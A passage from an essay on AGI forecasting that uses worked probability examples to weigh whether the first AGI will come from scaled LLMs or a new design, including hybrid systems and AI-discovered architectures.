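The report would raise her probability for a new design from 50 to 80 per cent (0.30/0.375). If it never appeared, her probability would fall to 32 per cent (0.20/0.625) under the same assumptions.

She should be more cautious about concluding that the new design will be explanatory. Suppose she had split her initial 50 per cent equally between explanatory designs and new statistical learners, and thought the report equally likely under both. Each would then rise from 25 to 40 per cent. A steeper curve for predicting text gives her no reason to favour either, but the test with the invented force might.

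Her friend Tom also starts at even odds but thinks researchers will find steeper designs whether or not the first AGI uses them. He therefore replaces her 15 per cent with 45 per cent, and the same report moves him only to 57 per cent. People can agree about a result and still disagree about what follows from it. Writing down these likelihoods before the result comes in makes it harder to choose them to suit a conclusion.

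### A language model joined to a program searcher

In one hypothetical case, the first AGI consists of a standard LLM, a program searcher and a checker. The LLM generates programs that might explain some data, the searcher combines and improves them, and the checker rejects those that fail.

Manifold's rules classify a system with several models by whichever model does most of the reasoning and planning. But measuring each part's share is difficult when the parts depend on each other. Suppose a system combines an LLM with a searcher and checker. The LLM alone solves 60 of 100 problems, the searcher and checker alone solve 2, and the whole system solves 80. The LLM adds 60 if we count it first and 78 if we count it second, an average of 69. The other parts add 2 if we count them first and 20 if we count them second, an average of 11. The LLM gets most of the credit, but if AGI requires 75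 correct answers, neither the LLM nor the other parts would qualify alone.

A better question is what has changed since 2026. Researchers could test this by connecting the new searcher and checker to an LLM from 2026. If the combination falls well short of AGI and works only with a better-trained LLM, the training view is mostly right. If the old LLM becomes an AGI once it has the new parts, training can't explain the difference. That would be good evidence for the explanatory-design view, provided that the programs represent causes and don't merely fit the data. If AGI requires both changes, each view is partly right.

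A commenter on *Foom and Doom 1* expects something similar, "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM", although he was thinking of the parts of the brain below the cortex. Byrnes doubts that this would work because he thinks the cortex matters most and that LLM developers already use whatever is useful from the rest of the brain.

### A new design found by AI systems

The other difficult case is an LLM that does AI research and discovers a design unlike its own, which is then used to build the first AGI. On a literal reading of the question, the people who expected a new design would be right. Defenders of the training view could reply that scaling the current approach was enough to produce that design, without a person having to invent it.

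Who is right depends on whether the LLM that did the research was already an AGI. If it matched people on nearly all cognitive tasks, it was the first AGI, and the question is about its design. But AI research might be easier to automate than most work, since a program can run an experiment and measure the result. An LLM could excel at AI research and still be unable to learn a new job over several months. In that case, the system it invented would be the first AGI.

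This possibility also affects the forecast from Lindy's law. If AI systems made research five times as fast, nine years of progress would take less than two. Success in training current models could therefore make a change of design more likely before AGI arrives. The speed-up might be smaller in practice, because large training runs take time and computers however many researchers there are. Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters who expect AGI to take a long time should revise their assumptions if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.
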